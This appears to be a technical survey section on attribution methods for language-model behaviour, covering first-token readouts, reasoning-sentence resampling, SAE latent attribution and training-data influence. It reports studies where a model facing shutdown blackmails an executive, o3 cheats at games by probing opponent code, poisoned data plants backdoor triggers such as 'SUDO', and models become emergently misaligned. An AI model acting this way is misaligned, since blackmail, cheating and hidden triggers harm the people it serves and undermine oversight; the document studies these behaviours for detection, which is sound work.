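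A model's first-token probabilities may not match its written answer if the answer opens with a word such as "Sure" or is a refusal. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, although its first-token probabilities can still be used to rank the options. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) add that the first token can match an option letter by accident, as "A" does in "A possible answer could be C".

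One way to avoid reading a model's answer too early is to start its reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the next token. On MMLU, this raised first-token accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1% for Gemma-2-9B, so much of its low score had come from reading the answer too early. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and Qwen-2-7B, which rose from 68.9% to 69.1%.

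Newer models still have the problem, though it depends on the prompt. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models, including Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, predict people's answers to political surveys. They varied the order and labels of the options and measured how well each model's answers agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they had to write a valid option in a fixed format. The study shows that first-token readings are unstable, but it doesn't measure how often they contradict the model's text, because it compares the predictions with people's survey answers.

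*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in Qwen3. The prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers would answer correctly and allows only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On 118 of the 120 prompts in one test, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together typically had a probability of about $10^{-15}$.

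A program that compares only the permitted numbers will rescale their probabilities, however tiny, and report a forecast anyway. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts scored 0.49 at distinguishing the questions that a reader model answered correctly from those it didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.62. All nine models that Guo and colleagues tested with this prompt typically gave the permitted numbers less than half the probability without this opening and more than half with it.

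An attribution map would not reveal this mistake, because the difference between the logits for "70" and "30" has ordinary gradients even if the model would never write either number at that point. Adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers is a quick check, and reading what the model writes next is a better one. A score can still be useful when the total is low. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, on MMLU, "True" and "False" were both extremely unlikely, but comparing them still predicted better than chance whether the model's answer was correct.

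Explaining the first token of an answer, even one the model generated itself, may explain little about the rest. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin solutions to math problems with less likely tokens. For Gemma4-31B without instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth most likely. The instruction-tuned version assigns its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, but its accuracy stayed nearly the same with the alternatives, so an explanation of that token would mostly explain how the model usually phrases its openings.

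### How often a behavior occurs

To explain a behavior rather than a wording, one can let the model answer many times and count the answers that show the behavior. If $B(y)$ is 1 for such answers and 0 for all others, the target is

$$q = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, B(y).$$

Researchers estimate $q$ from a sample because there are too many possible answers to add up. They then change or remove part of the text and sample again. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this with parts of a prompt and attributes the answer to the part whose removal changes it most often. One prompt asks how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle. In all five samples, the model answered 1. Without the request for hours, it usually answered 60, the number of minutes.

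Reasoning models write chains of thought before they answer, and an explanation can also credit individual sentences of that reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared two targets. For the first, they interrupted the reasoning before and after a sentence and made the model answer immediately. For the second, they let the model continue reasoning freely, either from the sentence or from a replacement with a different meaning. They sampled 100 times in each condition and measured the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers.

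Suppose a model first gets 20 as an answer, writes that it will check this by another method, and then calculates 19. If researchers force an answer right after the plan to check, it is still 20, so they attribute the change to the calculation. If they let the model continue, the plan nearly always leads to the calculation and to 19, so they attribute the change to the plan. Bogdan and colleagues found this pattern in 20 solutions to ten hard math problems. Calculations scored highest with forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt scored highest with free continuation.

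Both results can be correct, because a forced answer measures what the model can conclude so far, while free continuation measures which answer the reasoning is heading toward. Free continuation is the better target for explaining the final answer, but it takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would require more than 14,000 per solution.

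A model may also bring back an idea after researchers remove it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many times they must resample before an idea stays away, and compare outcomes only when it is absent from all later reasoning. In their scenario, a model about to be shut down can blackmail an executive, and another language model judges whether each reply is blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and their absence changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

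For yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, Macar and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the change in the rate of "yes" after each sentence, which shows the direction of the sentence's effect as well as its size. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified did make "no" more likely.

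The replacement text also matters. Inserting handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail had little effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. A score based on handwritten edits can therefore be low because text that doesn't fit has little effect on the model. Influence can also be spread over many sentences. When a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, the hint's influence usually built up gradually over the reasoning.

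Sampling requires no access to a model's internals, so it also works for closed models. Gerson and Aditya, in a study of cheating at tic-tac-toe and chess, could not restart OpenAI's o3 in the middle of its hidden reasoning, so they resampled whole actions, such as running a command. The score of action $A_i$ is the change it makes to the expected value of a measure $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid x, A_0, \ldots, A_i] - \mathbb{E}[m \mid x, A_0, \ldots, A_{i-1}].$$

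In their case, $m$ was the share of games in which o3 gave up points for a hint, out of all games in which it either took a hint or cheated. Trying to read the opponent's source code made o3 more likely to cheat later, even though the attempt failed. Because $m$ leaves out games in which o3 did neither, an action that only led it to lose honestly would not show up in $m$.

Gerson and Aditya sampled each condition only 20 times. At a rate of 50%, this gives a standard error of 11 percentage points for each rate and 16 for the difference between two such rates. With 100 samples, these figures fall to 5 and 7. They found the same pattern in all four games they resampled and describe the evidence as moderate. Detecting small effects takes far more samples, especially if the behavior is rare.

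### OpenAI's latent attribution

Repeating this procedure for every latent in a sparse autoencoder with two million of them would be far too slow. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use gradients to pick promising latents and sample new answers only to test those. The target is based on the log-loss $L$ of a completion $C$, which is minus its log-probability. Let $a_t$ be the activations at prompt token $t$ in a middle layer, $\bar a$ their average over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Write $s = a_t \cdot d_i$ for the projection onto this direction, $\bar s = \bar a \cdot d_i$ for its average value, and $L(s)$ for the loss as a function of the projection. Setting the projection to its average changes the loss by

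$$\Delta L = L(\bar s) - L(s).$$

A positive value means that the completion becomes less likely without the latent's usual contribution on this prompt. As in attribution patching, a slope can replace the separate run that each latent would need. With the gradient $g_t = \nabla_{a_t} L$, the first-order estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)(s - \bar s).$$

This is gradient times input with the average activation as the baseline. A latent gets a high score only if its direction favors the completion and its projection is above average. As a simplification, the formula uses the projection instead of the latent's own activation, so if two latents have similar directions, one can get credit for the other's activity.

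Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the tokens of the prompt. They then do the same for a second completion $C'$ of the same prompt, without the behavior, and subtract. This is a contrast target with a whole completion as the foil. The following invented numbers show why the subtraction helps:

| Latent | Projection above average | Slope of loss, bad answer | Slope of loss, good answer | Score, bad answer alone | Score, bad minus good |
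|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health topic | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Hostile tone | 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Medical jargon | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The health latent makes both answers more likely, so it ranks first when the method explains only the bad answer, but its effects cancel when the method explains the difference between the two answers. The jargon latent scores zero in both cases because it affects neither answer. It might still be far more active in this model than in another, and a method that compares the models' activations would then select it.

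There is also a mathematical link between these pairs and the rate of the behavior. Because the probabilities of all completions add up to one,

$$\nabla \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x) \,\big|\, B = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x) \,\big|\, B = 0\big].$$

The left side is the slope of the log-odds of the behavior. The right side is the average slope of the log-probability for completions with the behavior, minus the average for those without it. With enough pairs from the same prompt, the paired score estimates how much the log-odds of the behavior would fall if the latent's projection were set to its average. For example, a score of 1 would mean that the probability of the behavior falls from 50% to about 27%.

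This holds only if the model itself produced the completions and $L$ is the sum over their tokens rather than the average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using the model's own completions, because attribution should find what actually caused them. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, which is one reason to average over many.

The first case study examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad data from a narrow domain begins to behave badly in many other situations. The model in this study had learned to give inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 latents with the largest score differences. Many of these latents pointed toward tokens such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

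To test the latents, they subtracted each latent's direction from the misaligned model's activations and added it to those of a separate model that wasn't misaligned. GPT-5 graded the new answers. For many of the latents, subtracting the direction reduced misalignment in the first model or adding it caused misalignment in the second. The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and many of the selected latents again changed this behavior.

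In both studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing also selected 100 latents by how much their activations differed between the misaligned model and the separate model, a method used in earlier work at OpenAI. Fewer of these latents could steer the behavior, and their average effect was smaller.

The attribution method explains the difference in loss between two completions from one model, while the activation method compares two models and does not target an output. The attribution method's advantage could therefore come from using the loss, from comparing good and bad answers within one model, or from both. One could separate these explanations by comparing one model's activations while it writes good and bad answers, or by comparing attribution scores for the same answers in two models. Either way, the attribution method has a practical benefit, because its selection step works when no well-behaved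 version of the model is available.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It also steered the separate models most strongly toward the bad behavior, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". It promotes tokens such as "screaming" and "unacceptable" and is most active on heated political writing, and adding it makes the model's answers aggressive.

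The two behaviors may therefore share a cause inside the model, but the shared part could be little more than an extreme tone. An incendiary answer is likely to count as misaligned, and an emphatic one can easily endorse too much of what a user believes. Grading tone separately from content would help show whether the latent also produces harmful advice or unwarranted agreement in calm answers.

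## Tracing a behavior back to training data

Dupre la Tour and Mossing attributed a model's misaligned answers to a few SAE latents, but the model only began to give such answers after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. An explanation can also attribute the behavior to individual training examples. It still explains a number computed from the trained model, and each example's score estimates how that number would differ if the example had counted for more or less during training.

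Retraining the model without each training example in turn would directly measure that example's effect on a behavior, but it would take an impractical amount of computation. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate this effect from a single trained model. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

### Influence functions

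Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimize the average loss over $n$ training examples, and let $\phi(\theta)$ be the target. Give example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and train again. At the new minimum the slopes must again add up to zero, which to first order means

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z) = 0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for $\Delta\theta$ and applying the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on the target:

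$$I(z, \phi) = \frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

A positive influence means that more weight on $z$ raises the target. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so it should change the target by $-I/n$.

Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, and the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The best $\theta$ is their average, 3, and $H$ is 1. The influence of the 6 on $\theta$ is 3, so removing it should lower $\theta$ by 1, to 2. Retraining without the 6 gives 1.5. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because removing a third of the data is a large change.

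The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain each weight. Suppose an example pushes two weights upward with a strength of 1 each, and the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.25 along the second. Per unit of $\varepsilon$, the first weight moves by 0.25 and the second by 4. The second moves further because the other examples hardly constrain it.

Nobody can compute the exact Hessian of a large model. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates each layer's Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Grosse and colleagues first used it for influence functions in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), on language models with at least 810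 million parameters. Methods that need less compute replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and compare gradients. The derivation of influence functions also assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which real networks don't have, so the best check is to remove the highest-ranked examples as a group and retrain.

### The loss on a test example

The usual target is the loss on one test example, such as a prompt with a particular answer. Its negative, the log-probability of the answer, keeps the signs easy to read:

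$$I(z, -L_{\text{test}}) = \nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

This is positive if training on $z$ makes the answer more likely. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept Influence* that this target favors training examples that share the query's wording, even when the researcher cares about something more abstract, such as flattery.

The evidence for this complaint is mixed. Kowal and colleagues point out that BM25, a standard keyword search, can match or beat influence methods at finding the source of a fact. They also cite *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), but the word overlap in that paper is between the two sentences inside each influential example, and the examples looked quite unlike the query. In *Under the Influence* (2026), BM25 found all the relevant training text for reflexive pronouns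 such as "themselves", while influence methods found at most 30%. Influence methods did better than BM25 on most of the other tests.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the complaint in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and added distractors that copied the format of the test question but concerned a different function. With distractors, the influence method TRAK found almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC also got worse. BM25 did well throughout because it could match the functions' unusual names.

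The problem came partly from the loss used for the training documents. Where the model is confident, the gradient of the log-probability nearly vanishes, so the few tokens that state a fact can get lost among the rest of the document. Yu and colleagues used log-odds instead and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors, the share of correct documents that simple gradient matching found rose from 1% to 100%. The test answers were one token long, so changing the loss for the query rescales all its scores without changing their order. The improvement must therefore have come from the changes in how training documents were scored, which means the target didn't cause the problem.

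In other cases the target clearly matters. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed exact influences in a small image classifier and found that the logit and the loss ranked the training examples quite differently. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, including poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. They searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TracIn scored 0.87 when the target was the logit of the wrong answer and 0.48 when it was the loss on the whole response. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest using the logit and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

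A target has to include the tokens in which the behavior appears. When Li and colleagues corrupted the explanations in the training data instead of the answers, the best target changed too. Simple gradient matching then scored 0.60 when the target was the loss on the explanation and 0.24 when it was the answer's lead over its closest competitor.

### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues replace the test loss with the projection of a layer's activations onto a direction $v$, for instance a persona vector for "evil". The target is $\phi = v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})$, and the influence becomes

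$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ moves the activations toward "evil". The method also needs a text $x_{\text{test}}$ on which to measure the projection. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's answers that another language model, acting as a judge, rated most evil.

They then simplify the formula until it contains no gradients. Let $J_{\text{test}}$ and $J_z$ contain the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the weights, on the test text and the training example respectively. By the chain rule, the gradient of the projection is $J_{\text{test}}^{\top} v$ and the gradient of the training loss is $J_z^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$.

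1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes $-v^{\top} J_{\text{test}} J_z^{\top}\, \nabla_a L(z)$.
2. Replace $J_{\text{test}} J_z^{\top}$ with the identity as well, which leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$. The test text has now dropped out.
3. The vector $-\nabla_a L(z)$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Replace it with the difference between the activations for the training answer $y$ and those for the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt: $v \cdot [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$. This is Projection Difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had proposed for screening data with persona vectors.
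4. Leave out the model's own answer. What remains is a dot product, $v \cdot a(x, y)$, called Vector Filter.

The second step needs the minus sign, which some of Kowal and colleagues' equations omit. Without it, the highest scores would go to examples that push the activations away from "evil". Kowal and colleagues call the scores that take less compute first-order approximations, but that term is too favorable because nothing guarantees that the matrix in the second step is close to the identity.

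Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer can change the ranking a great deal. Suppose a prompt asks for a villain's monologue, and the training answer and the model's own answer both have a projection of 5. In another example, the training answer contains bad arithmetic and has a projection of 1, while the model's own answer has a projection of 0.2. Vector Filter uses only the training answers' projections, so it ranks the monologue first. Projection Difference ranks the arithmetic first, because it scores the arithmetic 0.8 and the monologue 0, since the model would already write such a monologue.

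| Method | What it needs | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Gradients and inverse Hessian | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Gradients and inverse Hessian | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | Activations and a new answer to each prompt | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | Activations | 57 s |

The times don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the last two methods have a larger advantage than the table shows.

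### Removing the examples and training again

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: Misaligned Opinions, Bad Medical Advice, Insecure Code and GSM8K Mistakes (math problems with wrong solutions). Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores and fine-tuned again. The judge then rated how evil the new model's answers were.

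Concept Influence did best on all four datasets and also beat ordinary influence functions for sycophancy and for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training on only the small set of top-ranked examples from Insecure Code gave an evil score about ten times as high as training on the whole dataset, which gave a score of about 1%.

The methods that needed less compute worked well on opinions and medical advice, where harmful answers look harmful. They were less reliable on GSM8K Mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. In one of these problems, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the solution doubles 48 instead of halving it. This error doesn't look malicious, so the answer's projection onto "evil" barely helps predict the effect of training on it.

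In one example, the model fine-tuned on Misaligned Opinions answered a question about how to get revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and it also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the SAE latents active on them and added up the influence of each group. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest. With Concept Influence, the top groups were about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all their influence came from the misaligned half of the data.

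The second list is much closer to what a person investigating the answer would want. The top group's score was almost 2,000 times the top score from ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little because one method measures changes in a loss and the other measures changes in a projection. Retraining gives stronger evidence, because removing whole groups changed the evil score more when Concept Influence had picked them.

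The methods ranked differently on OASST1, a collection of real conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The simple Vector Filter did best. The model fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest also scored 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the model trained on very small fractions of the data, though within the margin of error, and did better when it trained on more than 10%.

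### Many answers instead of a direction

Like a direction, a contrast between answers can keep the target from depending on one wording. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a judge score how aligned they were. They subtracted each question's average score from its answers' scores and used the results to weight the answers' gradients, so the target contrasts good answers with bad ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) applies the same idea to a single word by subtracting the gradient of an otherwise identical sentence with a neutral word in its place.

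Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by influence. Removing the 20% most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the 20% least influential raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. They averaged the results of each removal over 12 training runs. A harmfulness filter would treat all the examples alike because they are all bad advice, but the ranking distinguishes them by influence.

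In another test, half of the advice was good. A safety classifier, WildGuard, identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions. But filtering by influence was at least as effective at changing the misalignment rate. Kowal and colleagues used influence functions to explain only the most evil answers and subtracted nothing, so we don't know whether Concept Influence would also beat a target based on this kind of contrast.

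### The function of a unit

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a paper from ICML 2026, use influence functions to find the data that built a particular part of a model. The target $f$ measures how well the unit does its job, and only the unit's own weights, $\theta_u$, enter the formula:

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla_{\theta_u} f^{\top} H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u} L(z).$$

Their main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has reached "A" again, the head raises the logit of "B". Chen and colleagues feed the model blocks of random tokens that repeat. For each position $t$, let $r_t$ be the head's output, $y_t$ the token that followed the current token last time, and $u_{y_t}$ its unembedding vector. The target is the total that the head adds to the logits of these tokens, averaged over $M$ sequences:

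$$f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t r_t^{(m)} \cdot u_{y_t}^{(m)}.$$

Random tokens are useful because the head can't do well on them by remembering common phrases. The second type of unit is a head that attends to the previous token, and the target is its average attention on that token.

Chen and colleagues reran part of the training of four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period in which induction heads form. Ignoring the examples ranked most influential, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and training on those examples twice made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random examples had no such effect. All the versions eventually reached similar scores, so the influential examples mostly affected how fast the heads formed. The heads still developed when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the examples.

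Many of the top examples were repetitive: XML files, LaTeX, code, database rows, and one string that repeated "Aczg". This makes sense for a head that copies patterns. A person choosing training data by quality might well have discarded such text. To test the effect of the repetitive structure, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the structure of the top examples and write programs to generate more of them. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% across the four models.

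Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than it predicts the first 50 on average. This ability rose and fell with the induction heads, which is better evidence of a causal link than the earlier observation that the two appear at about the same time. But repetitive text could also improve the use of context through other parts of the model, and they acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible. They also applied the method to two larger OLMo-2 models, but only inspected the top examples and did not retrain the models.

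### Preference pairs and a change in behavior

Xiao and Aranguri at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a problem that had arisen unintentionally in training. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, it always refused, but when the request also said "no more than 50 words", it complied 95% of the time.

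Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses a direction that represents this change. To find it, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 such prompts, subtracted the earlier model's activations on the old refusal from its activations on the new harmful answer, and averaged the differences. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. The pair's score is the cosine between this difference and the averaged direction. The method resembles Projection Difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. Steering the earlier model along the direction also made it comply, again only when the formatting instruction was present.

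In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered math performance. The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that had generated the data.

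Once Goodfire had the direction, scoring all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged toxicity. Both alternatives did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs. This kind of projection may be good at finding a broad group of relevant pairs without ranking the most important ones first.

### A refusal policy as the target

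Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a paper from June 2026, explain a simple model of the model. They fit a linear regression that predicts how readily Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a prompt from the activations of 75 SAE latents. If $X$ contains the activations for many prompts and $Y$ the log-probabilities of starting the answer with "I can't", the weights of the regression are

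$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Habibi and colleagues call $W$ a symbolic policy. They take one training step on an example, measure the changes in $X$ and $Y$, and calculate the resulting change $\Delta W$. This separates two effects, since an example can alter how the model represents prompts or how readily it refuses them.

Training a model on a refusal to write about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as one would hope. It also moved a latent for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups toward refusal and a latent for copyright questions toward compliance.

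The overall score, $\Delta W \cdot W$, is harder to interpret. For small changes it equals the change in half the squared length of $W$, so it measures whether an example reinforces the existing weights, whatever they are. The latent for religious and ethnic groups had a negative weight, so it predicted compliance. Moving that weight toward refusal therefore lowers the score, even if the training was meant to increase refusals.

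The regression also predicted refusals correctly only 64% to 70% of the time, and in one test always guessing the more common outcome was right 68% of the time. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 examples and had a judge check whether it refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 79.5%. It was 80% when they removed the examples the method had flagged before fine-tuning, and 84% when people reviewed the flagged examples before removal. The original model had scored 85%. They trained each version only once and did not test removing random examples for comparison, so these differences provide little evidence about the target.

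### Retrieved examples and examples that matter

An example can look relevant without having much effect on the model. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured both relevance and effect in a small network trained on 5,000 artificial tasks with tables of data. Some of the tasks contained misleading shortcuts. When used to explain the network's reliance on shortcuts, TracIn put more shortcut tasks at the top of its ranking than influence functions did (1.81 times the base rate, compared with 1.60). But removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest had a larger effect. It changed the area under the ROC curve by 0.030 more than random removal did, compared with 0.023 for TracIn.

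| Target | Examples that rank highest | Comparison in the retraining tests |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of a planted wrong answer | Poisoned examples | Other targets and random removal |
| Projection onto a trait | Misaligned examples, often with a similar theme | Ordinary influence functions and cheap projections |
| Answers weighted by a judge | The most influential bad advice | Random removal and a safety classifier |
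| Function of an induction head | Repetitive text | Random examples |
| Difference between old and new answers | Pairs that reward harmful compliance | Random removal, gradients and a judge |
| Weights of a refusal regression | Examples that reinforce the current weights | Full dataset only |

The experiments use different models and data, so the table can't show which target is best. For a trait such as malice, a target based on judged answers is closest to the behavior, but it depends on the judge and the questions. A projection takes less compute and can screen data before any fine-tuning, but training may raise it without changing what the model writes. Kowal and colleagues and Goodfire also had a separate model judge the retrained models' answers, so they didn't rely on the projection alone.

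## Reward models, value functions and policies

Developers can also use pairs of accepted and rejected answers, like the ones Goodfire ranked, to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score, called the reward. They then train a language model to write responses with high rewards. Preference data only partly determine the reward, although it looks like a ready-made target for explanation because it sums up a whole response in one number.

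### Why only differences between rewards count

Most reward models rest on an assumption that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. Each response has a positive strength, and people choose between two responses with probabilities proportional to their strengths. If the strength of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the reward, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

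where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of 1 means that people choose $y_1$ 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Now add any function $g(x)$ of the prompt to the reward:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1) + g(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + g(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The preferences stay the same, just as softmax probabilities do when all the logits shift by the same amount. Training adjusts the reward model only through these differences, so preference data can't determine $g$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of more than two responses, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

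The zero point of a reward model's scores means little. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the same prompt and averaged each model's scores over the same set of one-token answers. The averages ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. A reward of −5 would be about seven standard deviations above average for the model with the lowest average and about seven below for the model with the highest.

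For attribution, the consequences depend on which parts receive credit. Suppose a user writes that their chest hurts. One answer advises calling an ambulance and the other advises rest, and both are polite. The reward is

$$r = \text{polite} + (1 + 2\cdot\text{chest})\cdot\text{ambulance},$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The first answer scores 4 and the second scores 1. The table gives the drop in the target when someone removes each feature, with politeness removed from both answers in the last row.

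| Target | "Chest" in the prompt | Ambulance advice | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the first answer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Same, with $g = 5\cdot\text{chest}$ | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Same, with $g = -5\cdot\text{chest}$ | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| First reward minus second, with any $g$ | 2 | 3 | 0 |

All three versions of the reward model rank the responses the same way, but the credit for "chest" ranges from −3 to 7. That credit comes from removing a word from the prompt, which compares rewards for two different prompts, and no preference pair does that. When the word is removed from the response instead, the prompt stays the same, so $g$ cancels and the credit is unaffected. If the explanation is of the difference between two responses' rewards, $g$ cancels for every feature, so credit for words in the prompt is meaningful too. The 2 in the last row means that chest pain makes the ambulance advice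 more valuable.

Restricting credit to the response is therefore safe, but it can miss causes in the prompt. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) holds the prompt fixed and measures how sensitive the reward is to each response token. GPT-4o then rewords the most influential parts without changing their meaning, and the procedure repeats until the reward model's preference flips. The paper also examines a reward model that learned from poisoned data to reverse its preferences when the word "SUDO" appears at the end of a prompt. Dividing the difference between the two rewards among the prompt tokens could reveal this trigger, which credit for response tokens could never do.

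### Searching for the best and worst answers

One way to learn what a reward model favors is to find the responses it scores highest and lowest. Christian and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Because all the answers respond to the same prompt, $g$ shifts every score equally and can't affect the ranking.

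Two models from the same developer produced different lists. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" near the top, and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of program code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect these words appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data.

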